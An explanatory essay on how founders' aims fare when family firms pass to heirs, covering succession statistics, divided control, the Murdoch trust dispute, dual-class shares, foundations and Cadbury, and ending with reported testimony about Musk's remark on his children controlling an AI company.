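In their model, some employees can do good work but make an effort only when the CEO can see how hard they are working. Structured practices make effort visible, but employees have less reason to respond if the CEO won't act on what the practices reveal. Every CEO faces some difficulty in disciplining people, for instance from a strong union. A family CEO faces more, because employees believe the family has promised not to punish or dismiss them. The practices are therefore worth less to a family CEO, who may reasonably decide not to adopt them.

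Suppose a system for monitoring the toolmaker's machinists would cost $200,000 a year and raise output by $500,000, provided managers dismissed the worst performers. An outside CEO would install it, and operating profit would rise by $300,000. With assets of $50 million, that would raise OROA from 14.0% to 14.6%.

The daughter might refuse because the founder had promised those people a job for life. She owns 20% of the shares, so keeping the promise costs her $60,000 a year and the other shareholders $240,000. That is sensible for her if she values her word, or her family's standing in the town, more than the $60,000. A researcher comparing the two CEOs would see only that the outsider had earned 0.6 points more and had a more modern factory.

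Whether this counts as bad management depends on whose aims you use to judge it. The other shareholders, who never made the promise, have lost money, but the founder might have been proud of her.

The model predicts that family CEOs will adopt fewer structured practices when the firm bears the family's name, because breaking a promise would damage their reputation more. It also predicts that strong unions will discourage the practices under both kinds of CEO. Scur and Lemos found evidence for both predictions. Family CEOs had less formal education, but that did not fully explain the difference.

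The evidence for the promises themselves is indirect, because a firm's family name doesn't show what the founder told the workers. Families who name a firm after themselves may be more traditional in other ways and slower to change how they run it, so their firms could have fewer structured practices even if nobody had promised anything.

Research on founders makes the explanation more plausible. According to Scur and Lemos, earlier work found that founder-run firms also score lower on management, and that a lack of skill or awareness doesn't fully explain why. An heir without a monitoring system may be running the factory as the founder did. In that case, the heir's firm scores lower than an outsider's partly because the outsider chose to change things.

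But promises can't explain every weak result. Pérez-González found little sign in American data that heirs were giving up profit to protect jobs. The results on labor market friction suggest that promises may matter more where losing a job does more harm.

Researchers can often distinguish an heir who gives up profit to protect jobs from one who is just a poor manager if they have data on pay and employment as well as profits. A firm whose heir protects jobs should lay off fewer people in a slump than similar firms do, while a poor manager has no particular reason to avoid layoffs and may lose good employees to better-run competitors.

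### How many firms reach the third generation

People in business often claim that only 30% of family firms reach the second generation and only 13% reach the third. Both figures come from a single study of 200 Illinois manufacturers, which the family business researcher John Ward published in 1987 using business records from 1924 to 1984. They do not prove that families soon lose whatever the founder built.

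Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at ‘survival’ statistics* sets out what Ward found. Only 20% of the manufacturers still existed in 1984 as independent firms with the same name. The same families still owned 13%, a figure that Oregon State University also gives as a share of all the businesses studied. That gives the following breakdown:

| Outcome by 1984 | Firms | Share of the sample |
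|---|---|---|
| Independent, same name, same family | 26 | 13% |
| Independent, same name, different owner | 14 | 7% |
| No longer independent under the same name | 160 | 80% |

Ward (2011) writes in *The Challenge of Keeping a Family Firm Alive* that 13% of successful family businesses last "through the third generation". The popular version changes "through" to "into", which implies that 87% of firms never reach the founder's grandchildren. But a firm that the grandchildren run for 30 years and then sell has lasted through the third generation. The mistake is so common that Ward and McClure (2020) made it too, writing in *Family Business Succession* that about 13% of family businesses make it "into the third generation".

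The same thing happened to the figure for the second generation. The Family Business Consulting Group, which Ward co-founded, says that 30% of family businesses survive to the end of the second generation. Ward himself wrote only that "less than two-thirds" do, which could mean 30% or 60%.

The magazine's correction counts 30 years as a generation and says that 32% of the firms lasted at least 60 years. But that percentage covers only the 160 firms that had disappeared, so it represents about 51 firms. The magazine also describes the sample as manufacturers that existed in 1924. If they all did, the 40 survivors were also at least 60 years old by 1984. In that case, about 91 of the 200 firms, or 46%, lasted at least 60 years, although not necessarily in the same family.

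Even with the right wording, the 13% is a poor guide to a new firm's chances. The sample included only manufacturers that existed in 1924, so it left out every firm that had already failed and makes survival look easier than it is for a new firm. The Great Depression then made it harder for the sampled firms to survive. The study also didn't compare them with similar firms that had no controlling family. Many of those would have disappeared over 60 years too, so the figure can't show that family control makes a firm less likely to last.

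The study also counted a sale as a failure. It excluded a firm from the 13% if the firm had merged, taken a new name or passed to another owner, even if the family had sold it at a large profit. The Family Business Consulting Group adds that the figure excludes families who transferred the firm to its employees or carefully wound up a business in a dying industry.

Selling one company may also be part of a family's plan for its other businesses. The magazine cites a 2012 study by Thomas Zellweger and colleagues of 118 participants, whose families controlled 3.4 companies on average and had controlled 6.1 over their history. By Ward's method, the average family would have had 2.7 failures, even though many of these families were still active in business.

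The founder's aims can also outlast the firm, or disappear while it prospers. The next table shows four possible outcomes for the toolmaker and its foundry.

| What the daughter does | Would Ward have counted the firm as surviving in the family? | Does the town keep a foundry? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the firm and the foundry | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the firm but moves all casting abroad | Yes | No |
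| Sells to a larger company that changes the name but keeps the foundry | No | Yes |
| Goes bankrupt | No | Probably not |

The daughter who moves the casting abroad would count as a success in Ward's data, although she has given up what her parent cared about most, while the daughter who sells would count as a failure, even if she chose the buyer because it promised to keep the foundry open. But selling is riskier than it appears in the table, because once she has sold her votes, she can't stop the new owner from closing the foundry a year later unless she wrote the promise into the contract.

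## What happens when control is divided among several heirs

The toolmaker's daughter could decide the foundry's future alone because she held 71% of the votes. Many founders leave no single heir with that much control. Bennedsen, Nielsen and Wolfenzon (2004) point out in *The Family Behind the Family Firm* that owners typically split a firm evenly among their children. An even split can hurt profits if the heirs take money out of the firm or lose interest in running it. It also means that several people's votes decide whether the firm keeps pursuing the founder's aims.

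### How a 60% block shrinks

Suppose instead that the toolmaker's founder owns 60% of the company, many small investors own the other 40%, and each share carries one vote. The founder leaves the 60% stake to three children in equal parts, and each of them leaves their part to three children of their own, again divided equally.

| | Founder | Each of three children | Each of nine grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
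| Share of votes | 60% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Relatives needed for a majority without outside votes | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Personal loss when $100 leaves the firm | $60 | $20 | $6.67 |
| Personal gain when profit rises by $1 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | $66,667 |

The family still owns 60%, but after one handover all three children must agree to have a majority without outside votes. If two of them fall out with the third, the pair has 40% of the votes and will win unless investors with more than half of the outside shares side with the third. Small investors, who had no influence under the founder, can now settle a family quarrel.

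Families rarely grow this evenly. If the three children had one, three and five children of their own, there would still be nine grandchildren, but the only child would hold 20% of the votes and each of the five siblings 4%.

The heirs' interests also diverge. The child who runs the firm draws a salary and may want to reinvest the profits, while a sibling with another career would rather have dividends. As the last row of the table shows, a grandchild who spends years making the firm more profitable gets less than 7% of the gain as an owner, so the most talented grandchild may prefer to work elsewhere.

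### Why each heir might take money first

Economists call moving value out of a firm to benefit someone who controls it "tunneling". For example, one of the toolmaker's heirs might own a trucking company and get the toolmaker to overpay that company for deliveries.

Suppose each $100 of overpayment leaves the heir with only $50, because the rest goes on unnecessary trips and legal fees. The founder would have lost $10 on such a deal, gaining $50 but bearing $60 of the cost. A daughter with 20% of the shares bears only $20, so she comes out $30 ahead. Her overall gain or loss also depends on what her two brothers do:

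| | Her brothers take nothing | Her brothers take $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| She takes nothing | $0 | −$40 |
| She takes $100 | +$30 | −$10 |

Whatever her brothers do, she is $30 better off if she takes the money. If all three take it, each ends up $10 worse off than if none had, and the outside investors lose $120. The temptation is stronger for the grandchildren, who would each gain about $43 by taking $100. The heirs could promise one another not to take money, but such a promise is hard to enforce if they can't see each other's deals.

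### Founders' sons in Thailand

Bertrand, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Mixing family with business*, compared the family trees of 93 of Thailand's largest business families with the groups of companies they controlled. Larger families had more relatives involved in owning and controlling the businesses. The founder's sons were central, both as owners and as board members, especially if the founder had died.

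Companies tended to perform worse when sons were more involved, and again the link was stronger after the founder's death. A living founder can stop a son from overcharging one of the family's companies, or threaten to disinherit him. After the founder dies, the sons may have similar shares and nobody with authority over them. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that equally powerful descendants then compete to take resources out of the firms for themselves.

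They offer this as a hypothesis, and other explanations could fit the same results. The sons might be poor managers whom the founder had kept in check. Tracing money between the companies would be one way to tell. If a brother is tunneling, part of what one company loses should turn up in another company in which he has a bigger stake, whereas bad management would produce no matching gain.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with families bringing in more sons when a business is in trouble. An earlier draft of the Thai study makes this less likely. According to Bennedsen and colleagues, it covered 69 business groups and found lower operating performance in families with a higher proportion of men. Business trouble could lead a family to put more sons on its boards, but it wouldn't change how many sons the founder had.

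The result also conflicts with the idea that a small pool of candidates is the main problem, because a founder with more sons has more candidates to choose from. But a large business group has many senior jobs, so a family may give one to every son without choosing among them.

### Larger and more complicated families in Denmark

The Danish researchers studied how a family's structure affects who takes over, using 3,169 changes of CEO between 1995 and 2002 at private firms in which one member of the controlling family held all of its shares. The table shows how often a child, stepchild or child-in-law became CEO. It leaves out cases in which a spouse, sibling or parent took over.

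| Owner's adult children | Changes of CEO | Share going to the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 387 | 9.0% |
| Two | 684 | 21.6% |
| Three | 322 | 34.8% |
| Four or more | 73 | 31.5% |

Couples whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Researchers used this as an instrumental variable and found that extra children make a family succession more likely.

Bennedsen and colleagues also conclude that the effect turns negative from the fourth child onward, perhaps because siblings compete or because each has less reason to prepare for a job that will probably go to someone else. The evidence for this downturn is weak. The drop is about three percentage points in a group of only 73 firms, so it could easily be chance, and the curve they fitted to the data peaks at almost four children. The safer conclusion is that the effect levels off.

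Remarriage made more difference than divorce. Among owners with adult children, 24.4% of those in a first marriage passed the job to the next generation, compared with 20.3% of those who had divorced and stayed single and 10.9% of those who had remarried. After the team adjusted for other characteristics, divorce without remarriage had no detectable effect. Of the owners who had children with several partners, 12.4% passed the job on, compared with 22.8% of those who had children with one.

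The team's explanation is that an owner with two sets of children may not want to choose between them, or may expect them to fight. To check whether quarrels between the parents were responsible, the team looked at owners who divorced within two years after the handover and found that they were about as likely as other married owners to choose a child. But remarried owners whose children all had the same two parents also chose a child less often, and the study was too small to show that having a second set of children made a further difference.

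An owner who hires an outside CEO to avoid a fight among the heirs may also get higher profits, since unrelated CEOs perform better on average. But hiring an outsider doesn't settle who will control the firm, because the children can still inherit the votes and quarrel over what the new CEO should do. Samuel Curtis Johnson avoided this by dividing S.C. Johnson & Company into three independent firms, one for each child who wanted to run a business.

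### The Murdoch family trust

The dispute over Rupert Murdoch's media companies is unusual because court documents record what the founder wanted to protect. Murdoch built Fox Corp., which owns Fox News, and News Corp., which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. A family trust held about 40% of the votes in each.

Michigan Public's *Rupert Murdoch buys out 3 of his children* (2025) traces the trust's terms to Murdoch's divorce from his second wife, Anna. She accepted $110 million instead of half his wealth, on condition that the four children from his first two marriages, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, got equal stakes and votes. Murdoch later gave his two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, equal financial stakes but no votes. After his death, any three of the four older children could have outvoted the fourth.

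Murdoch saw keeping the companies influential and conservative as his legacy, according to NV's *Проблемний син і боротьба за спадок*, a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's report on the court file. He wrote that it would be a disaster if they fell into the wrong hands. He chose Lachlan, who shares his outlook and is, if anything, more ideological. James had criticized the family outlets' coverage of climate change before he left News Corp.'s board in 2020 over its editorial content, and he has also criticized Fox's support for Donald Trump.

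The trust was irrevocable, meaning that changing it required the beneficiaries' permission or a court order (Associated Press, *Nevada high court weighs public access to secretive legal spat*, 2025). In 2023 Murdoch tried to change it so that after his death Lachlan alone would control the votes. Prudence, Elisabeth and James opposed the change, and the case went to a probate court in Reno, Nevada.

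Murdoch and Lachlan argued that the companies needed stable leaders and a consistent conservative position to keep their audiences. Murdoch also said Lachlan's control would benefit all the children financially (Fortune, 2024). If they were right, an heir who cared only about money would also have kept Fox conservative. The heirs' values would matter most if a conservative Fox became less profitable than a moderate one, which the case did not test.

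In December 2024 the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, ruled against Murdoch and Lachlan, finding that they had acted in bad faith. In a 96-page opinion quoted by PBS, he called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent regardless of the effect on the companies or the beneficiaries. He also found that the trustee and the three directors who approved the change had breached their duties to the beneficiaries, according to *Hemliga handlingarna avslöjar spelet bakom Murdochs tronskifte*, Realtid's Swedish account of the documents.

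Gorman also doubted Murdoch's claim that James and his sisters planned to remove Lachlan and change the companies' direction. Murdoch's evidence included a memo that Elisabeth's representative had written after watching *Succession*, a television drama about a media family, but Gorman read it as a proposal to bring in a mediator. He found that Lachlan had told his father, without evidence, that James was a source for a critical author, and that one of Lachlan's own advisers had given that author more than 14 hours of interviews with Lachlan's approval. A founder who relies on one heir to describe the others can therefore misjudge their aims.

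The court's decision led to negotiations, and the family settled in September 2025. Prudence, Elisabeth and James gave up their interests in the companies for about $1.1 billion each, funded partly by selling about $1.4 billion of the trust's shares. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Rupert Murdoch’s real-life ‘Succession’ battle just ended in a multibillion-dollar deal*, reports that the new family vehicle holds 36.2% of Fox's voting shares and 33.1% of News Corp.'s. Lachlan controls those votes, while Grace and Chloe share the financial benefits.

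The $3.3 billion also bought out the three siblings' claims to future profits, so it doesn't measure how much Murdoch would pay to protect his values. The quarrel was also about more than politics. James and Lachlan had been rivals for the top job for a generation, and James left the company in 2015 after learning that his father planned to make Lachlan CEO of 21st Century Fox instead of him. Even if the three siblings had shared Lachlan's politics, they might still have fought to keep their votes.

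The Murdoch succession deal guarantees that Lachlan decides whether Fox News stays conservative. That makes a conservative Fox News much more likely but does not ensure it, although Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch's $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025) says it does. Lachlan could change his mind, and the new trust runs only until 2050, when he will be in his late seventies.

### When heirs check one another

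Dividing control among several heirs may also protect a firm from the worst of them. A sole heir can sell the toolmaker's foundry to a friend for half its value, while one of three heirs may need a sibling's support to do so. Dividing control may protect the founder's aims in the same way. Suppose each of three heirs independently has some chance of wanting to close the foundry. The table shows how likely the foundry is to close under three decision rules.

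| Chance that each heir wants to close it | One heir decides | Majority of three decides | All three must agree to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Majority voting protects the foundry if most heirs are likely to share the founder's aim, but it makes closure more likely if most are not. Founders with unusual aims will often face the second case, because children tend to be less unusual than their parents. Murdoch, who trusted one heir but not the other three, seems to have believed he faced it. A veto helps in both cases, but it would also let one stubborn heir keep the foundry open while it bankrupted the company. Siblings also tend to think alike, which makes each of these checks weaker than the table suggests.

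The Murdoch case is the best evidence here that heirs can stop one another. Three heirs blocked a plan that both the founder and his chosen successor, Lachlan, wanted. But they needed an irrevocable trust and a court to do it, and nine months later they gave up their votes for a large sum. The case also doesn't show that the heir they blocked was a bad one, since Fox had performed strongly under Lachlan and his father.

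The Thai results suggest that equal power alone doesn't make heirs good at restraining one another. Companies did worse when more of the founder's sons were involved, even after his death, when equal power should have restrained them most. The brothers may have found it hard to watch each other because, in a large family group, each runs companies that the others rarely look into.

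## Rules and structures founders leave to bind their heirs

Heirs with equal votes often fail to restrain one another, so a founder may try to restrain them with rules and legal structures. The table lists five common devices, starting with the one that leaves the heirs the most freedom.

| Device | What the heirs give up | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-class shares | Nothing | The heirs who hold the extra votes |
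| Family constitution | Whatever they agree to give up | The relatives who signed it |
| Unrelated CEO | Daily management | The heirs, by dismissing the CEO |
| Trust with a stated purpose | The votes, if the trustee is independent | Whoever the trust's terms allow, or a court |
| Foundation | Ownership and votes | The foundation's board, within limits set by law |

### Dual-class shares and expiry dates

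Dual-class shares protect a family from outside shareholders, but they don't make an heir follow the founder's aims. The toolmaker's founder used them to leave the daughter 71% of the votes, and she is free to close the foundry that the founder kept open.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that about 35% of American companies going public in 2025 had dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights, up from about 10% in 2000. They cite a study of listed American companies between 2001 and 2017, which found that a founding family held the extra votes at 89% of dual-class firms.

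In February 2018 Robert Jackson, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, argued that the extra votes founders hold through dual-class stock should expire. He accepted that these votes can give a founder time to build a company without pressure for quick results. But he warned that if they last forever, investors also have to trust the founder's children and grandchildren, whom he called "corporate royalty". IR Impact's *SEC's Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018) quotes him as saying, "In America, we don't inherit power, and we don't hold power forever." He urged stock exchanges to accept dual-class companies only if other shareholders would eventually get a say.

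A sunset provision is a rule that ends the extra votes. At the toolmaker, it would cut the daughter's share of the votes from 71% to 20%. The outside investors would have 50%, so they could close the foundry with the support of either heir.

Jackson's team studied 157 companies that went public with dual-class shares between 2001 and 2016. According to the SEC's *Data Appendix to "The Case Against Corporate Royalty"*, 71 had a sunset provision and 86 did not. More than nine years after listing, the median market-to-book ratio was 1.83 at companies with a sunset and 1.49 at those without one. After adjustments for industry, profitability and other differences, the ratios were similar for the first two years. From the third year on, the ratio was about 0.66 lower at companies without a sunset.

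The team called the analysis preliminary, and it provides little evidence about heirs. Even the oldest companies in the sample had been on the stock market for only about 16 years, so many founders were probably still in charge. Heirs are also unlikely to have caused a discount that appears in the third year.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2019. At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies had a 14% higher market-to-book ratio on average. This premium then shrank and became a discount after about seven to nine years.

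Cremers and colleagues suggest that extra votes are most useful while a young founder still has a vision to carry out. Later, founders tend to sell shares while keeping most of their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their decisions. The researchers therefore support letting outside shareholders vote, seven years after listing, on whether to keep the structure. They also warn that investors may have been overexcited about some companies at first, which would have let the founders demand both a high price and extra votes. The price would then have fallen back regardless of who held the votes.

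Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, providing a rare test of their effects. According to Adams and Ferreira, share prices rose at companies that had adopted dual-class shares some time after their founding, and fell slightly at those that had used them from the beginning. This also suggests that extra votes do more harm in older companies, though it is hard to separate the effect of a new law from other news that moves all share prices at once.

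Few controllers give up their extra votes voluntarily. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of dual-class companies switched to a single class within ten years. Adams and Ferreira report that in a sample studied by Kim and Michaely (2019), two-thirds of companies had a sunset provision to end the extra votes, but most of these took effect only if the controller transferred shares or let a stake fall too low, which the controller could avoid. The shares must pass to someone when the founder dies, so a sunset triggered by a transfer could end the family's extra votes at the first handover. But some charters let the shares pass into a trust, and Jackson's team counted those charters as having no sunset.

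Families do pass control from one generation to the next, though a reply to Jackson on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) called this a "theoretical possibility". Many families also sell. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of 142 American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. About half had been taken over by 2004, the same rate as at similar single-class companies.

Extra votes can even make a sale easier. If each of the toolmaker's shares carried one vote, a buyer would need 501 of them for a majority. With dual-class shares, the buyer needs only the daughter's 200, unless the charter removes their extra votes when they leave the family. Adams and Ferreira explain that an owner who knows more about the company than the buyer may hold out for too high a price, and that this hinders a sale less when fewer shares have to change hands. Easier sales are good for efficiency but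 might dismay a founder who created the shares to keep the company in the family.

A sunset is no better at protecting the founder's aims, because it transfers power from heirs who might share those aims to investors who mostly never claimed to. Jackson defends sunsets on grounds of fairness and share prices. Even if he is right about both, a founder who cares about the foundry may reasonably reject a sunset.

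### Family constitutions

A family constitution is a written agreement among relatives about how they will deal with the firm. Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo (2017), in *Family Constitution and Business Performance*, interviewed six Spanish consultants who help families write them. A typical constitution begins with the firm's history and values. It then sets rules on which relatives can work at the firm, how the family will choose a successor, and when owners can sell their shares. Writing one usually takes six to eight months, and all family members involved in the firm, except in-laws, normally sign it.

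The relatives who signed the agreement can agree to change it. Even if they don't, only some of its rules are easy to enforce. A court can decide whether a cousin offered her shares to the family before selling them to a stranger, but it would struggle to decide whether she had been loyal to the town.

The consultants said that families with serious conflicts generally never finish writing a constitution. So the families who most need one are less likely to have it. This also makes the effect of constitutions hard to measure, because families who can agree on 40 pages of rules may run their firms better even without them.

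Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo compared 265 family firms that had received a government subsidy to write a constitution with 265 similar firms that had no constitution. They concluded that firms performed better within two years of adopting one. The table shows each group's operating return on assets (OROA), in percent.

| | Median, with constitution | Median, without | Mean, with constitution | Mean, without |
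|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year before | 3.15 | 3.20 | 4.53 | 5.23 |
| One year after | 1.74 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 1.56 |
| Two years after | 1.26 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Five years after | 1.42 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The medians in the first two years differed by only 0.03 points, and in the second year the mean was lower at firms with a constitution. From the third year on, there was no statistically significant difference.

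The paper's main result uses a different measure, the change in OROA over two years divided by its starting level. By this measure, OROA grew by an average of 224% across the sample, even though its mean and median both fell sharply. A few firms that started with almost no profit may have driven the result, because even a small gain is a large percentage of a starting level near zero. The evidence that constitutions raise profits is therefore weak.

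The association was stronger at firms with several family owners, later generations in charge, or an unrelated CEO. That makes sense, because these firms have the most potential disputes for a constitution to prevent. But the study measured only profits and debt, so it can't show whether heirs who signed a statement of the founder's values later followed them.

### Unrelated managers under family owners

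A founder can also tell the heirs to keep their votes but hire an unrelated CEO, which often seems to raise profits. It does less for the founder's aims, because an unrelated CEO seems less likely than an heir to keep the founder's promises. A founder might find a CEO who cares about the firm as much as the founder, but the heirs could use their votes to dismiss that CEO.

The evidence is mixed on whether controlling owners dismiss weak managers. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of companies that went public in the 1990s, in which CEOs were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results at dual-class companies than at others. A later study of venture-backed companies found the opposite. Adams and Ferreira found no sign in their own data that CEOs last longer at dual-class companies.

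### Trusts with a stated purpose

A trustee ordinarily holds shares for the benefit of particular people, such as the founder's children, but in a purpose trust the trustee holds them to achieve an aim. The toolmaker's founder could put the ten-vote shares in a trust whose purpose was to keep a working foundry in the town. The daughter could still receive dividends from other shares, but the trustee would cast the votes that now let her close the foundry.

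The founder then has to worry about the trustee. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who ignores its terms, but a town's foundry can't, so the founder needs to give someone else the right to enforce the trust's purpose and decide who will replace that person. If the daughter can appoint the trustee, the trust may restrain her very little.

Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo cite research on the drawbacks of adding a trustee. Someone has to monitor the trustee, who in turn has to monitor the managers. A trustee might also keep a hopeless foundry open because closing it would lead to a lawsuit.

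Researchers have largely not measured how well such trusts preserve a founder's aims, partly because the terms are often private. Jackson's team knew which charters allowed shares to pass into a trust but couldn't get full details of the trusts. The Murdoch trust's terms held even when its founder opposed them, but they protected his children's equal votes rather than his political aims.

### Foundations that own the firm

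A founder who doesn't want the heirs to own the firm can give it to a foundation. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an irrevocable transfer to a nonprofit institution whose most important goal is to preserve the company. The founder writes a charter, and a board carries it out. Members of the founding family often sit on the board, but the family can't sell the foundation's shares or demand dividends from them.

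Foundations control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In Germany, the physicist Ernst Abbe set up the foundation behind the optics company Zeiss in 1889 and wrote employee rights into its statute. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, about 400 Danish foundations own companies, and those companies account for around 10% of the country's private business. The foundations' typical goals include the company's survival, charity and support for the founder's family, according to a talk by Thomsen reported in Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*.

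Nobody can dissolve a foundation while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt. In Denmark, changing the charter generally requires a public authority's approval. Foundations can still change a great deal. Novo Nordisk's present foundation, for example, dates from 1989, when two rival foundation-owned companies merged.

Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. Founders who chose this structure usually wanted the company to last, so the survival results are evidence about whether their values were kept, as well as about performance. But those results don't show whether the company treated its employees or its town as the founder would have.

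A founder who gives a company to a foundation may have built an unusually solid business that would have lasted under other owners too. Thomsen and colleagues note that some founders choose a foundation because no descendant is willing or qualified to take over, so a comparison with family-owned firms may partly reflect which families had a suitable heir.

There is less evidence about returns. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies remained financially competitive and scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on ratings of environmental, social and governance performance. Such ratings reflect what a rating agency values today, which may differ from what a founder valued in 1889. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* presents a project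 on the form of ownership the foundation itself practices, so some of the research also has an interested sponsor.

The main danger of leaving control to a foundation is a weak or complacent board. Shareholders can dismiss the directors of an ordinary company, and a buyer can take over a badly run one, but a foundation has no owners and can refuse every offer for the company. Its board members also have to interpret the charter. Their values can drift as an heir's can, although they can't sell the company and keep the money.

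### Cadbury after the family left

The British chocolate maker Cadbury is a test of whether values can last when no owner has a duty to keep them. It began as a Quaker family business in 1824, but the family no longer controlled it when the American food company Kraft bought it in 2010.

Suddaby, Ng and colleagues (2024) argue in *When the Family Leaves the Business, Can Their Values Remain?* that Cadbury's values continued to guide decisions even under Kraft's ownership. They used company archives, the writings of chairmen from four generations of the family, and interviews with past and present managers. One of the researchers, Matthew Cadbury, belongs to the family, which gave the team unusual access but is also a reason to be cautious about a conclusion that flatters the family.

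Researchers who studied Cadbury use the term "sacralization" for the way a company comes to treat certain values as inviolable. Cadbury's managers turned Quaker beliefs into broader principles, such as honesty, fairness and equality, that people of any religion could accept. They judged decisions by whether they were morally right as well as profitable, and put the interests of the whole organization and its community above those of any one group. The researchers cite the appointment of the company's first female director in 1913 as evidence that it acted on its values.

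The account of how values spread inside Cadbury is plausible, and it helps explain why they outlasted the family's Quaker faith. The claim about the years after 2010 is much weaker. Honesty and fairness were supposedly among the company's central values, but Kraft's ownership began badly on both. During the takeover, Kraft said it expected to keep open the Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Days after winning control, Kraft announced that the factory would close after all, and Britain's Takeover Panel publicly criticized it for its earlier statement.

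Managers at the old Cadbury sites may have kept working as before, so one broken commitment doesn't prove that every value disappeared. But Suddaby and colleagues chose Cadbury as an extreme case of values that endured, so we can't tell from it how often values endure. They mention that Barclays, Lloyds and the shoemaker Clarks also had Quaker roots. Comparing what happened to the values of all these companies would better test whether sacralization preserves values.

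The founders might also have disagreed that their values survived. Turning a religious duty into a general principle makes it easier for employees to accept, but also removes what made it Quaker. A foundation with a suitable charter could have refused to sell Cadbury to Kraft, but it couldn't have made anyone at the company believe in Quakerism.

### Stopping drift without blocking correction

Founders make mistakes, and some good decisions become mistakes as the world changes. A rule strict enough to stop heirs from abandoning the founder's aims will also stop them from correcting those mistakes. Adams and Ferreira make the same point about dual-class shares, which protect leaders whether their vision is right or wrong.

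Suppose the toolmaker's heirs propose 100 changes to the founder's rules over the years, of which 70 would abandon something the founder was right to care about and 30 would correct a mistake. The table compares three ways of deciding on them, including a review panel that judges 80% of each kind correctly.

| | Harmful changes that go through | Corrections blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
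| The heirs can change anything | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Nobody can change anything | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A review panel decides | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the panel does best here. A completely fixed rule would do better only if fewer than 20 of the 100 changes were corrections. A founder who is very sure of being right will tend to expect few corrections and so choose a rule that is too strict.

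The proportions also change with time. After 60 years the foundry may be poisoning the town's river, so more of the proposed changes will be corrections. But the heirs will probably care less about the town by then, so they may also propose more changes that the founder would have been right to oppose. You therefore can't tell from a rule's age whether to relax it.

Who sits on the panel matters most. The panel may approve whatever the heirs want if they appoint its members, or nothing at all if it is made up of the founder's old friends, who choose their own successors. The toolmaker's founder could instead let the town council decide whether the foundry may close, since the rule exists for the town's benefit. The council would know if the foundry was poisoning the river, but because the town pays none of the foundry's losses, the council might keep it open until the company went bankrupt.

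## How control of an AI company could pass to heirs

Heirs could inherit voting control of at least one large AI developer. Elon Musk held about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, when SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026. At OpenAI and Anthropic, no founder personally holds enough votes to leave control to a child. One conversation about leaving control of an AI company to a founder's children has been reported, but only by Musk's opponents in a lawsuit.

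### Musk's reported remark about his children

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. In 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company that could raise more money. OpenAI described those talks in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published that January while Musk was suing the company. By this account, Musk demanded full control because not having it had hurt him in the past. When the group discussed succession, he surprised the others by "talking about his children controlling AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that outperforms people at many tasks).

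Altman, now OpenAI's CEO, gave a fuller version under oath on May 12, 2026. He testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalled Musk saying roughly that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children."

Some reports made Musk's remark sound firmer than it does in the words Bloomberg quotes. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted control to pass to his children. In Bloomberg's quotation, Musk was thinking aloud about a question he had barely considered.

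Even the weaker version warrants caution. Both accounts come from OpenAI's side, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. OpenAI's statement reproduces notes of a September 2017 call but quotes none for the remark about the children. Altman was recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". However, Altman was under oath and described a conversation that other people had heard.

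Musk had testified about two weeks before Altman, and press reports of Altman's testimony include no reply from Musk on this point. Both men said they wanted OpenAI to develop AGI without putting it under any one person's control, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract that said so. A contract ending Musk's control on a set date would have made the question about his death much less important.

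The court never had to decide whether Musk made the remark, because he had sued too late. An advisory jury reached that finding on May 18 after deliberating for about 90 minutes, and the judge adopted it (Gold and Delouya 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk complained that nobody had ruled on the merits and said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

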